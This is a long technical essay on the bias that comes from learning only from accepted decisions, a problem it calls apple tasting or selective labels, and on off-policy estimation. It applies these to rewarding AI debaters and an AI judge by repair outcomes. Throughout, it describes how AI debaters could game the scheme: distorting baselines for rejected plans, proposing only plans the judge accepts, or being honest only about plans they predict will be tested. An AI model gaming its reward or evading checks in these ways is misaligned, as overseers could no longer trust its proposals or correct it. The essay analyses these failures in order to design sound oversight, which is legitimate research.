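The judge seems to improve with each step when measured by failure rate, but the firm does worse. The firm can't tell from its records of accepted repairs how many successes it has given up.

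If the proposer gets no reward when the judge rejects its plan, training will steer it towards plans the judge accepts. These may be sound, but they may also just be familiar or have flaws that are hard to see. The proposer also stops suggesting the types of plan that the judge wrongly rejects, so the judge gets fewer chances to reconsider them. If the judge accepts a type of plan one time in ten, and the proposer comes to suggest it in only one case in ten, the firm will try it in one case in a hundred.

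*Strategic Apple Tasting* (Harris et al., 2023) studies a related problem in lending and hiring. Applicants can change what the decision-maker sees in order to get accepted, and the decision-maker learns the outcomes only for those it accepts. Debaters have more freedom than these applicants because they can change both the plan and the case for it.

### The price of checking rejections

The phrase "apple tasting" comes from a model of this situation by Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*. A learner sees a series of apples and must taste or discard each one. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it.

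The harm from not seeing rejected plans' outcomes depends on which mistakes the learner has to rule out. Suppose the firm faces 10,000 faults, and debaters propose 100 types of repair, 100 times each. Only one type works. If the firm could see how rejected repairs would have turned out, it could reject everything until it saw one that would have worked, and so make only one mistake. Without that information, testing every type once can mean 99 failures, and testing none means missing 100 successes. If instead 99 types worked and one failed, the firm could accept everything until it saw a failure. It would again make only one mistake, because it sees the outcome of every repair it accepts.

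Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, restate a general bound that Helmbold and colleagues proved. Take any non-random method that works when the learner sees every result, and suppose it accepts at most M₊ bad apples and rejects at most M₋ good ones. Helmbold and colleagues turn it into a randomised method for tasting T apples that makes, on average, at most this many mistakes:

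M₊ + 2√(T × M₋)

The square root comes from a trade-off between tasting bad apples and rejecting good ones. Suppose the learner tastes each apple it would otherwise reject with a small probability r. This adds at most rT tastes of bad apples. The learner makes about 1/r wrong rejections before it notices each error, so it makes about M₋/r wrong rejections in total. The sum of these two terms is smallest when r = √(M₋/T), which makes both equal to √(T × M₋).

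In the firm's example, M₊ is 0 and M₋ is 1, so the judge should try about 1% of the repairs it would otherwise reject. The bound is 200 mistakes in 10,000 cases, or 2%. As the number of cases grows, the bound rises but becomes a smaller share of them. With a million cases, it would be 2,000 mistakes, or 0.2%.

Raman and colleagues prove that the growth is sometimes unavoidable. They assume that some rule in a known set classifies every apple correctly. Depending on the set, the lowest achievable number of mistakes stays bounded, grows like √T or grows in proportion to T. With feedback on every apple, the √T case doesn't exist. So for some sets of rules, a learner could stop making mistakes after a fixed number if it got feedback on every apple, but will keep making them if it gets feedback only on the apples it accepts.

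The firm's results are noisy, so no rule will predict them all. For this harder case, Raman and colleagues count how many more mistakes the learner makes than the best rule in the set. They find that the best learner's excess is between √(LT/8) and 3√(LT log T). Here T is the number of cases, and L, the Littlestone dimension, is the number of mistakes an ideal non-random learner might have to make with full feedback and no noise. With L = 1 and 10,000 cases, the excess is between about 35 and 910 mistakes.

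A learner can check rejected plans without choosing them at random. Chase and Mehalel (2024), in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, give a non-random method and prove that, if some rule in the set is always right, anything learnable with randomness is learnable without it. Their bound is roughly √(log T) times the bound for randomised learners. But they assume that whether an apple is good doesn't depend on whether the learner tastes it. Debaters who could predict which plans the firm would test could choose to be honest only about those plans.

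In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) let the learner see all the cases in advance and choose their order. Their example is a company deciding which job applicants to interview first in order to learn what to look for in an application. This freedom helps with some sets of rules, for which the number of mistakes grows no faster than log T or stops growing. It doesn't help much in the firm's example, because the firm has to test the types whatever order it chooses. By their criteria, it still makes on the order of √T mistakes, up to logarithmic factors, to find one good type among many bad ones.

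These bounds count every mistake equally, which is more reasonable for apples than for repairs. A plan that could wipe the firm's order records, for example, is too dangerous to test even 1% of the time. The models also assume each result is known immediately, but the firm waits 90 days and may reject many more good repairs in the meantime.

### Training on accepted cases

When an organisation trains a model on its own past decisions, the training data has the same gap. Machine-learning researchers call this the selective labels problem (studied by Lakkaraju et al., 2017, and Kleinberg et al., 2018, among others). The standard example is bail, where a court can see whether a released defendant commits another crime, but not whether a jailed defendant would have. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other cases in medical testing, child welfare, hiring, lending and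 content moderation.

Sometimes the missing result exists but nobody has looked at it. An untested patient either has the disease or doesn't, and a later test might show which. Other results never exist, such as whether a rejected loan applicant would have repaid. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) separates these two cases. Rejected repairs are the second kind, so the firm can't recover their results by investigating further.

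Retraining can make the problem worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example of a model that accepts only one kind of case, and every case of that kind succeeds. The next version is trained only on the accepted cases, so its training data contains only successes, and its training error is lowest when it is as confident as the settings allow. A judge that the firm retrains on accepted plans could become more confident in its existing preferences in the same way, without learning anything about the plans it rejects.

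De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, explain that standard corrections, which give more weight to accepted cases that resemble the rejected ones, often fail even when the records contain everything the decision-makers knew. If the judge has never accepted a certain type of plan, there may be no similar cases to give more weight to. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using cases on which human experts consistently agree. For the firm, this would mean treating a type of plan as bad because judges always reject it. This is sensible if the judges have good reasons, but not if one unlucky run put them off.

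The problem is harder when the decision-maker knew things that the records leave out. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of a courtroom judge who sees more than the algorithm does. This is less of a problem with an AI judge that reads only the debate, because the firm can store the full transcript. A human judge may know something about the delivery system that neither debater mentioned.

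Companies already train AI systems under these conditions. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system for detecting payment fraud. Approving a fraudulent payment eventually leads to a chargeback, but blocking an honest one leaves neither a chargeback nor a purchase to learn from. The developers train the new system on both approved and blocked payments. For the blocked ones, a language model writes a formula that turns signals such as the scores from the old and new fraud models into a reward.

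This gives the system some reason to reconsider payments that its predecessor blocked. But the reward for a blocked payment is still an estimate that can't be checked against a chargeback, much like the firm's baseline for a rejected repair. The language model gains nothing from whether a payment goes through, whereas the debaters gain from distorting the baseline. None of these studies trained AI debaters, so we don't know how quickly a debate would settle into wrongly rejecting plans.

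### Why the winning plan disappoints

Rejected plans can stay underrated indefinitely, while the plan the judge picks tends to be overrated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this happens even if each estimate is right on average. Suppose two plans are equally good, and the judge's estimates of them have independent, normally distributed errors. Picking the plan with the higher estimate favors the one with the higher error, so the winner's estimate is too high by an average of 0.56 standard deviations of the error. The average is 0.85 with three equal plans and 1.54 with ten.

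Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that also covers plans of unequal value. It compares the chosen plan with the plan whose true value is highest. The chosen plan's estimate is at least as high as the best plan's, because the judge picked it, and its true value is no higher. Its error is therefore at least as large as the best plan's error, which averages zero.

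The disappointment shrinks slowly as the gap between the plans' true values grows. Smith and Winkler simulated three plans whose true values are one standard deviation apart. They first reported an average disappointment of 0.22, then corrected it to 0.54 in 2007. The judge picks the best of these plans 73% of the time. Errors that the plans share do less harm. If both repairs depend on the same supplier and the judge is too optimistic about that supplier, both estimates rise and neither plan gains an advantage.

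Suppose the firm's repair plans A and B have a 60% and a 70% chance of working, and the judge's estimates of those chances have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The judge picks plan B 76% of the time. Its estimate for the chosen plan averages 72.0%, but the chosen plans work only 67.6% of the time, so it overrates them by 4.4 points on average. It underrates the rejected plans by the same amount, but the firm never sees this because it doesn't carry those plans out.

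The overrating does no harm by itself. As *Valuing Winners* (2026) points out, a decision-maker's loss compared with the best choice depends only on which option it picks, not on the estimate. The overrating becomes a problem when the firm uses results to correct the judge. If the firm sees that repairs work less often than predicted, it might tell the judge to lower all its estimates. If the alternative is to do nothing, the judge will then reject more repairs, including those it had already underrated.

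The disappointment can be greater when most proposals are bad. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies systems in which a language model proposes changes and keeps those with good measured results. If a change makes things worse by one unit and the measurement error has a standard deviation of one unit, the change will look like an improvement 16% of the time. When it does, the measurement is too high by 1.53 units on average, so a loss of 1 looks like a gain of 0.53. The same would happen to a judge that approves repairs whenever they look better than doing nothing.

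Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards what the judge would have expected before hearing about the plan. Suppose repairs have an average chance of success of 0.65, and their true chances vary about as much as the judge's errors. The judge should then halve each estimate's distance from 0.65, so that 0.80 becomes 0.725 and 0.50 becomes 0.575. Unlike a general cut, this raises the low estimates as well as lowering the high ones. But Ben-Haim asks where the starting expectation comes from. If the firm takes it from its own records, the starting expectation for a type of repair that it dropped after one success in four will come from that record.

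## Estimating the rejected plan's value from past decisions

The firm's records are misleading about rejected plans because the judge's opinion determined which plans the firm tried. The firm can correct for this if chance also played some part. Suppose it usually carries out the plan the judge favours but occasionally, at random, carries out the other one. It can use the results of those few random choices to estimate the many results it never saw. This is off-policy estimation, which uses records made under one way of choosing to estimate how another would have performed.

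Such an estimate could also serve as the baseline in an outcome reward. If the baseline came from the debate, debaters would gain by distorting it, but the past results of similar plans don't depend on what the current debaters claim.

The methods come from statistics and research on contextual bandits, problems where a learner sees a situation, picks one action and learns only that action's reward. The experiments below involve rankings, bail decisions, health advice, summaries and code, not debates between AI systems.

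### What the firm has to log

Each debate adds one row to the log:

| Entry | Symbol | What it is in a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Context | x | The transcript, including both plans |
| Action | D | The plan that the firm carried out |
| Propensity | p | The probability with which the firm selected that plan |
| Reward | Y | The plan's result, 1 for success and 0 for failure |

The firm should log the judge's verdict as well as D, because D may differ from the plan the judge favoured. It should also record p when it draws lots, because p is much harder to work out afterwards.

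### Weighting the rare trials

Suppose the firm logs 1,000 debates over plans A and B. The judge favours plan B every time, and the firm carries out plan B with probability 0.9 and plan A with probability 0.1. As before, plan B works 70% of the time and plan A 60%.

Inverse propensity weighting divides each result by the probability of selecting the plan that produced it. The estimate of plan A's success rate is

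(1/n) × Σ 1[D = A] × Y / p

n is the number of debates, Σ means adding up over all of them, and 1[D = A] is 1 if the firm carried out plan A and 0 otherwise. Each plan A result counts ten times because the firm tries plan A in only one debate in ten. In 1,000 debates, the firm on average tries plan A 100 times and succeeds 60 times, and 60 × 10 / 1,000 is 0.6, the true rate. *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2016) credits the method to Horvitz and Thompson in 1952. Chen and colleagues' scheme for keeping forecasters honest divides by the same probabilities.

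The estimate is right on average but noisy, partly because the number of trials each plan gets varies. Suppose the lots select plan A 110 times and plan B 890 times, and each plan succeeds at exactly its true rate. Plan A's 66 successes give an estimate of 0.66, and plan B's 623 give 0.69. The estimated gap is 0.03 instead of the true 0.10, only because plan A had ten more trials than expected and plan B ten fewer.

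The self-normalised version removes this error by dividing by the total weight instead of the number of debates:

Σ (1[D = A] × Y / p) ÷ Σ (1[D = A] / p)

When p is the same in every trial of plan A, this is plan A's success rate in those trials, 66/110 or 0.60.

Self-normalised weights give a much more precise estimate of the gap between the two plans than plain weighting does. With plain weighting, one debate's contribution to the estimated gap has a variance of 0.7/0.9 + 0.6/0.1 − 0.1², or 6.77, so the standard error over 1,000 debates is √(6.77/1,000), or 0.082. With self-normalised weights, the variance of the estimated gap is about 0.21/900 + 0.24/100, which gives a standard error of 0.051. Plain weighting would therefore rank the two plans in the wrong order about 11% of the time, compared with about 3% for self-normalised weights. The precision of plain weighting also depends on the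 arbitrary choice of whether to count successes or failures. If the firm counted failures, the standard error would drop to 0.066 with the same repairs and data.

This exploration causes about ten extra failed repairs, because the firm tries plan A about 100 times and plan A fails 10 percentage points more often than plan B. The table shows other ways to split the 1,000 debates.

| Share of debates in which the firm tries plan A | Standard error, plain | Standard error, self-normalised | Extra failures |
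|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.246 | 0.156 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.082 | 0.051 | 10 |
| 50% | 0.051 | 0.030 | 50 |

At 1%, neither method can reliably detect a gap of 0.1. The firm would have to wait for more debates or explore more.

Self-normalising introduces a small bias when there are few trials. In simulations for *Marginal Density Ratio for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2023), it reduced the error in some settings with very large weights, but in others it made little difference or slightly increased the error. In *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (2020), Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues use it to calculate a lower limit that the value of a way of choosing will probably exceed. A cautious firm could compare plans by that limit, so that a plan with three lucky trials wouldn't rank first.

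### Predicting the missing results

The outcome-model method, which *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) calls the direct method, uses no weights. The firm trains a model m on the log to predict from a transcript whether a given plan will work. It then averages the predictions for plan A over all the debates, including those where it carried out plan B:

(1/n) × Σ m(x, A)

This is less noisy, but any error in the model becomes an error in the estimate. If debaters have learned to write transcripts that make plan A sound reliable, the model might predict a 0.95 chance of success, and the firm would conclude that plan A is better than plan B.

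The doubly robust method starts from the model's prediction and uses the weighted trials to correct it:

(1/n) × Σ [ m(x, A) + 1[D = A] × (Y − m(x, A)) / p ]

If the model predicts 0.95 and plan A works in 60% of its trials, the results fall short of the predictions by 0.35 on average. The corrected estimate is 0.95 − 0.35, or 0.60. In large samples the method gives the right answer if either the model or the propensities are right, which is why it is called doubly robust. A firm that chooses between plans by lot knows the propensities exactly, so even a bad model can't bias its estimate.

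Even a crude model makes the estimate more precise. A model that predicts 0.5 for every repair reduces the standard error of the gap from 0.082 to 0.053, because the firm now multiplies errors of 0.5 instead of results of 1. A better model reduces it only slightly further. Suppose half the delivery systems are new and half are old, plan A works on 80% of new systems and 40% of old ones, and plan B works on 90% and 50%. A model that predicts these rates exactly still gives a standard error of 0.047, because whether any single repair works is mostly luck.

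*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) applied doubly robust estimation to contextual bandits and concluded that it almost always improves on inverse propensity weighting. It may not improve on a good outcome model, because correcting the model's estimates adds noise.

The firm can also use all these methods to evaluate a different judge. In the weighting formulas, it replaces 1[D = A] with the probability that the new judge would have picked the plan that the firm carried out. For a judge that picks each plan half the time, plan A's results get a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5, and plan B's get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56. But the estimate applies only to the debates in the log, because once debaters train against the new judge, they will argue differently and may propose different plans.

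### Averages but not single debates

Gabriel and colleagues stress that without strong assumptions, even a perfect randomised trial can't show how often one option would have beaten the other in the same case. This limits the penalties a firm can base on its log.

In *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, Koch and Imai (2025) study penalties that depend on what the rejected options would have led to. They assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the choice and the results, and that every option had some chance of being chosen. Even then, researchers can work out the average penalty from data only if the penalty is additive, meaning a sum of terms that each depend on one option's result.

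Suppose the firm wants to fine the judge whenever the chosen plan fails and the rejected one would have worked. The fine depends on both results at once, so it isn't additive, and the firm can't estimate how often the fine would apply unless it knows that plan A never works where plan B fails, or the reverse.

The firm could instead penalize the judge by the rejected plan's result minus the chosen plan's. This penalty is additive, so the firm can estimate its average. But with two plans, it ranks judges in the same order as the success rate of the plans they choose, because it equals Y(A) + Y(B) − 2Y(D), where D is the chosen plan, and the judge influences only the last term.

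With three or more options, considering what the rejected options would have led to can change which decision is best. In Koch and Imai's example, a court can release a defendant, release them under supervision or detain them. The court can't estimate a penalty for releasing someone who commits a crime that supervision would have prevented, because it depends on the same person's results under both release and supervision, and the court never sees both. A penalty for detaining someone who would have stayed out of trouble after release depends only on the unseen result of release, so a court with suitable data can estimate how often it applies.

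### When the judge never picks at random

If the firm always follows the judge and the judge always favours plan B, plan A's propensity is zero. The weight 1/p is then undefined, and there are no plan A results to weight. Without further assumptions, plan A's success rate could be anything from 0 to 1. Statisticians call the missing condition overlap, which means that every option had some chance of being chosen in every kind of case.

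Sometimes a judge picks one plan in some debates and the other plan in the rest, but never at random. Suppose it picks plan A in 100 of 1,000 debates, for unrecorded reasons, and 60 of those repairs work. Plan A might have failed in all the other 900 debates or worked in all of them, so its success rate across all 1,000 is between 0.06 and 0.96. The range would be just as wide with a million debates if the judge picked plan A at the same rate.

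An outcome model will still produce a number for plan A, but only by extrapolating. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) points out that many models fit the data equally well but disagree about untried cases. Its example is a risk score that advises judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, on releasing people before trial. The data came from a randomised experiment with 1,891 cases, but the experiment randomised only whether the judge saw the score. A fixed formula determined the score itself, so no defendant could have received a different one.

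Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore work out every outcome that the data and stated assumptions allow, and choose the rule that does best in the worst case. Their method can safely classify more people as low risk if they give a new violent crime a low enough weight, but it keeps the existing rule if they give it a high one. For the overall recommendation on bail, the data were too noisy to justify any change. A firm that used this method on plans it had never tried would often keep its judge's existing preferences, including the mistaken ones.

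A judge's stated confidence can't be used as the propensity. Suppose the judge reports being 90% sure that plan B is better, and the firm then carries out plan B. If the firm would have done so every time, plan B's propensity is 1, not 0.9. If the firm logged 0.9 for plan B and 0.1 for plan A, the plain estimate would be 0.78 for plan B, which is too high, and 0 for plan A, which the firm has never tried.

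An AI judge's verdict can be random if its developers sample its output. The chance of each verdict is then a real propensity, but it can be hard to measure. If the judge writes out its reasoning first, the probability of its verdict may be close to 1 once that reasoning is written, even though another run would have reasoned differently. The firm could run the judge several times and count the verdicts, but if the judge favours plan A in one run in ten, there is a 43% chance that none of eight runs will favour it. It is simpler to ask for one verdict and then draw lots with known odds.

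### What the judge knew and the log leaves out

The estimates also go wrong if there is confounding, which means the judge acts on something that affects the results but isn't in the log. Suppose a human judge knows how old each delivery system is, but the debaters never mention it. Plan A is cheaper, so the judge favours it for the 500 new systems and plan B for the 500 old ones. The firm carries out the favoured plan 90% of the time.

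| | New systems | Old systems | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 360 successes in 450 | 20 in 50 | 76% |
| Plan B | 45 successes in 50 | 225 in 450 | 54% |

Plan B works 10 percentage points more often on both kinds of system, but plan A looks far better overall because the firm mostly uses it on the easy ones. An analyst who has only the transcripts would see that the firm tried each plan half the time and use a propensity of 0.5. Weighting or an outcome model trained on the transcripts would then give the same misleading figures, 0.76 for plan A and 0.54 for plan B.

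If the firm logged the odds it used in each debate, it can estimate each plan's success rate correctly without knowing how old any system is. Dividing successes by those odds gives plan A a total of 360/0.9 + 20/0.1 = 600, a success rate of 0.60, and plan B a total of 45/0.1 + 225/0.9 = 700, a success rate of 0.70. The judge may favour a plan for any reason, as long as the final choice depends only on the verdict and the draw. The method fails if somebody can overrule the draw. If engineers refuse to try plan A on old systems that look especially fragile, the logged odds are wrong in exactly the cases where plan A would have failed.

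### The dispute over decision markets

In a decision market, traders' bets on an action count only if the organisation takes it. Advocates of these markets have argued for years about the same problem, which is whether the prices show what an action would cause or only what tends to happen when somebody takes it. Robin Hanson, the economist who proposed the markets, calls their use in government futarchy.

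*Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) gives an example in which the two differ even though everyone knows the same facts. Voters want to know whether electing Clinton or Bush would make a North Korean nuclear attack more likely. The example has seven equally likely states, and an attack happens in two of them whoever wins. Clinton wins in three states, one of which has an attack, and Bush wins in four, one of which has an attack. Market prices would therefore imply a risk of 1/3 under Clinton and 1/4 under Bush, although the election result doesn't affect the risk. The estimates differ because whether the North Korean leader stays in power affects both the election and the risk of an attack.

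In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson accepts that such gaps can occur, but only when the decision uses information that the prices don't reflect. To avoid them, he suggests either letting the market decide or letting people who know what the decision maker knows trade in it. He also suggests making the moment of decision clear.

*Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), by the blogger Dynomight, argues that letting the market decide doesn't solve the problem. Suppose coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organiser will flip whichever coin has the higher price and cancel bets on the other. Coin A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for coin B. If other traders find out that coin B always lands tails, its price will collapse and the trader will get a refund. If they find out that it always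 lands heads, the trader will win.

A user of the forecasting site Manifold set up this market, with the truth about coin B due to be revealed a day before closing. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, traders soon pushed coin B's price to 90%.

Dynomight also proves that no change to the payouts can make traders always bid what they believe, as long as low prices cancel the bets. Two traders might agree about everything that could happen if the bets go ahead but disagree about what would have happened otherwise. Every payout formula gives them the same expected return from the same bid, so their bids can't reveal the disagreement. This is another case of the overlap problem, and the proof doesn't apply if every option has some chance of going ahead.

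In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson replies that the coin example depends on information arriving after traders set prices but before somebody decides. An organiser can avoid this by taking prices just before the decision. If the decision time is uncertain, the organiser can hold a new market at each possible time, with waiting as an option. Dynomight had noted that the coin market's prices were right by the time it closed, but also described a version that closes at a random moment, where the bias can last until the end.

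One commenter on Dynomight's post defends the markets differently. Suppose tests have a 1% chance of showing that amputation is the best treatment for a patient. Betting on amputation at a low price is then nearly risk-free, because the organiser will cancel the bets unless the tests show this. The price will overstate how good amputation would be for the patient, but only while it is too low for amputation to be chosen. On this view, the market may still pick the best option, but its prices would not be accurate enough to estimate the value of a rejected plan.

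A debate can easily have the order of events that Hanson warns about. Suppose the firm asks for forecasts before the debate, to stop debaters from copying each other. Plan B has a 0.7 chance of working. Plan A's chance is either 0.9 or 0.3, each equally likely, and the debate will reveal which. The judge will pick plan A only if its chance turns out to be 0.9, so a debater who is scored only when the firm carries out plan A should forecast 0.9. Plan A's chance before the debate is only 0.6, so a firm that compared the early forecasts would wrongly think plan A was better. Collecting forecasts after the last argument and before the verdict avoids this problem, but they can still be off if the judge knows something the debaters don't.

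Randomising removes the bias regardless of what the judge knows, provided that the firm scores the forecasts only on plans it picked at random. Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that the market would have approved. He expects this to give good estimates of what happens without a change, and it costs less than making changes that the market opposes. A commenter asks whether the bets would need to apply only to the random rejections. They would, at least if the market approves half of all proposals, because fewer than one rejection in twenty would then be random. A firm using Hanson's method would also never try a change that the market rejected, so it would learn more about doing nothing but would never discover that it had been rejecting a good type of repair.

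### Plans with many steps

The weights stay manageable when a debate leads to one choice between two plans. But if the firm chooses separately at each step of a repair, it has to multiply the weights of all the steps. Suppose a repair has ten steps and the firm tosses a coin to choose between two options at each. Any particular sequence has a propensity of 1/1,024, so a log of 1,000 repairs will contain about one example of it. With 20 steps, the firm would need about a million repairs to expect one match.

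*Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (2026) shows how much large weights can increase error when a system chooses ranked lists, such as search results, instead of plans. For lists of 14 items, plain weighting had a mean squared error of 314.8, almost all of it from noise. Self-normalising the weights reduced this to 10.6, although the part due to bias rose from 1.0 to 4.0. Combining self-normalised weights with an outcome model reduced the error further, to 6.6.

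Another common remedy is to cap the weights, which also reduces noise but adds bias. If the firm capped weights at 5 in the two-repair example, each plan A result would count five times instead of ten, and the plain estimate of plan A's success rate would be 0.3 instead of 0.6.

The firm can avoid the problem by drawing lots once, between complete plans. Plan A's propensity is then 0.1 however many steps it has. But the firm learns only about the plans as written, not about a mixture of their steps. This option isn't available if a new debate is held before each action, as Irving and colleagues suggest for robots.

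The problem is much worse when a firm evaluates a new debater instead of a new judge. A debater's action is its whole argument, and the weight is the probability that the new debater would write that argument divided by the probability that the old one would. If the new debater is just 1% more likely to write each word of a 1,000-word argument, the weight is 1.01 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 21,000.

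*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses weights of this kind to train language models on human preferences, and caps the weights to keep training stable. The method combines the weights with a model of which answers people prefer, and works in large samples if either the weights or the preference model is accurate. Its data are more complete than the firm's, because the people who supply the preferences see both answers before picking one, whereas nobody sees the results of both repairs.

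### Two studies with language models

Two recent studies suggest how these estimators behave with real language-model output. In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025), seven students used an AI health coach and rated 280 of its replies. The coach could answer directly or use a tool, such as a web search or a program that analysed data from the student's watch or phone. Ozolcer and Bae wanted to know how well the coach would have done if it had always used a tool, or never used one.

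They had not logged the probability of each choice, so they trained classifiers to estimate it. For tool use, the estimates were off by about 16 percentage points on average. They capped the weights at 50. They used self-normalised weighting to estimate a score based on whether the tools worked, and a doubly robust method to estimate satisfaction, then combined the two into a total.

Always using a tool had the highest total, 0.304 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.524), compared with 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198) for never using one, but the intervals overlap. Always using a tool also did worse on each part of the total, with 0.229 against 0.328 on the tool-based score and −0.654 against −0.623 on satisfaction. It leads only in the total, which Ozolcer and Bae calculate with different weights for students with high and low health literacy.

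They also report that constant tool use would have lowered satisfaction by 1.4 standard deviations among students with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities. But the study had only seven students in four groups, so at least one group had at most one member. It supports logging a firm's odds and checking whether an average hides harm to some kinds of case more strongly than it supports any conclusion about when a health coach should use tools.

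In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) study confounding. When people choose which language model to use, their tastes affect both the choice and the rating. Someone who likes short summaries may pick a model known for them and then rate it highly. Jin and Syrgkanis combine a large log of such choices, a small experiment that assigns models at random, and a simulator that reruns any model on a stored prompt. They prove that, under their assumptions, the experiment and the simulator are enough to find each model's true average rating. The log can make the estimate more precise, but no amount of logged data can replace the experiment.

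They tested this on 20 models' summaries of 48 news articles, using scores from another language model. They built both the log and the experiment by resampling these scores, so the confounding was artificial. The table shows how far the recommended model fell short of the best one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Size of log | Randomised ratings | Experiment alone | Best method that also uses the log |
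|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.0170 | 0.0128 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.0121 | 0.0128 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.0140 | 0.0120 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 0.0118 | 0.0120 |

The log helped when there were only 20 randomised ratings. With 200, the experiment did slightly better without it.

The doubly robust correction did worse than its reputation suggests. Jin and Syrgkanis compared it with the plain outcome model for four ways of training that model. The correction reduced the error in only one case, from 0.048 to 0.039, when the model was trained on just the confounded log. When the model was trained on just the experiment, the correction nearly doubled the error, from 0.084 to 0.161. The likely reason is that the experiments were small, so the corrections were mostly noise. A firm with only a few random trials of each type of repair could have the same problem.

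A second test used AI-written fixes for software bugs, and the best method depended on what the reward measured. One method summarised each fix by features such as its size and how much of the code it touched. It did well when the reward mostly measured features like these, but fell behind when whether the fix worked made up more than about a quarter of the reward. An outcome model for debates could fail in the same way if it learned from how thorough or well organised an argument was, because neither guarantees that the fix will work.

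## Running or simulating both plans

Sometimes the firm can run both plans, or see the rejected plan's result anyway, so it doesn't have to estimate that result. The table sorts decisions by what the firm can find out about the rejected plan.

| Kind of decision | Example | What the firm can see |
|---|---|---|
| Resettable | A software fix that the firm can try on a copy | The rejected plan's result from the same starting point |
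| Divisible | A repair for 500 similar delivery systems | The rejected plan's average result on other systems |
| Visible either way | A small purchase of one of two listed shares | The later price of the share it didn't buy |
| One-off | Replacing the firm's only warehouse | Nothing about the rejected plan |

Small trades are the easiest case, because a fund choosing between two shares can score the debaters' forecasts for both, whichever it buys. Neither debater then gains by steering the fund towards the more predictable share. This works only if the trade is too small to move the price. If the fund decides against buying a tenth of a company, the price it later sees isn't the one it would have seen after buying, because the purchase would have pushed the price up.

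Software is more *resettable* than anything physical. *Rollback* (2026), a paper on training robots, points out that a physical environment generally can't return to an identical earlier state. Even with software, the firm can restore only what is inside the copy, such as its order database, and not a customer who left after a late parcel. A decision can therefore be partly resettable. The firm can use the copy to test whether a fix clears the backlog, but not whether customers come back.

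### Replaying from a saved state

Suppose the fault is in the firm's scheduling software, and the firm can run a copy of that software on recorded orders. It can then compare the two plans as follows:

1. Save the copy's complete state, including its database, clock and random-number generator.
2. Install the chosen plan, run the recorded orders and note the result.
3. Restore the saved state and check that nothing differs.
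4. Install the rejected plan, run the same orders and note the result.
5. Credit the chosen plan with its own result minus the rejected plan's.

This gives the firm a baseline that the debaters can't distort with claims about an untried plan. If the firm sets the winner's reward to this difference and the loser's to zero, only the debater with the better plan gains by winning.

One comparison is still weak evidence of which plan is better. If the plans succeed independently with probabilities 0.6 and 0.7, they tie 54% of the time, and the worse plan wins 39% of the remaining comparisons. But runs on a copy use few resources, so the firm can repeat them.

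The firm also has to rerun the plan it has already tried. Suppose plan B failed in real use and plan A then worked on the copy. Plan B would still be the better plan if it would work 70% of the time on a second try and plan A only 60%. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measured how much difference a second try makes. They collected 62 failed runs by AI agents that issue refunds, cancel orders and correct stock records in a simulated back office, and asked 13 models to replace one action in each run. Their software restores the state before that action, makes the change and lets the same agent finish, five times. As a control, it does the same with the agent's original action.

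Restarting the failed runs at random steps without changing anything succeeded in 27.7% of attempts. The best model, Grok 4.7, had a success rate 51.3 points above its control, but the differences between the 13 models were too small to rank them reliably.

Small differences between proposals could greatly affect whether the agent succeeded. In one run, the agent had sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation. Nine models each rewrote the email, and with each rewrite the agent succeeded in four or five of five attempts, compared with one of five for the control. Another model changed a refund one step earlier. The agent then failed all five times, although it would have succeeded in three of five attempts if left alone.

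Canale and Soulis also checked whether agreement between models could replace the replays. GPT-6 Astra blamed the same step as most other models in 87% of the runs, the highest rate of any model, but it ranked eighth at fixing the runs. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between agreeing with the others and fixing the run was only 0.43. A firm that scored debaters by a panel's verdicts would have the same reason to check those verdicts against results.

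### Replaying one decision in seven

Running two branches from every decision takes a lot of computation. In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) replay only a sample of decisions and use the results to correct predictions for the rest. Their agent answers questions that need several linked facts, such as where the founder of a museum was born. It can search, read a passage, check a claim or give its final answer. It scores 1 if both the answer and the list of supporting passages are correct, and 0 otherwise.

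The agent's software saves its state before each decision. To replay a decision, it restores that state twice, runs the agent's action once and an alternative once, and lets the same fixed version of the agent finish both. Call the difference between the two scores D. A predictor trained on earlier replays supplies a provisional credit d for every decision, and each decision has a known probability q of being replayed. The final credit is

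d + (S/q) × (D − d)

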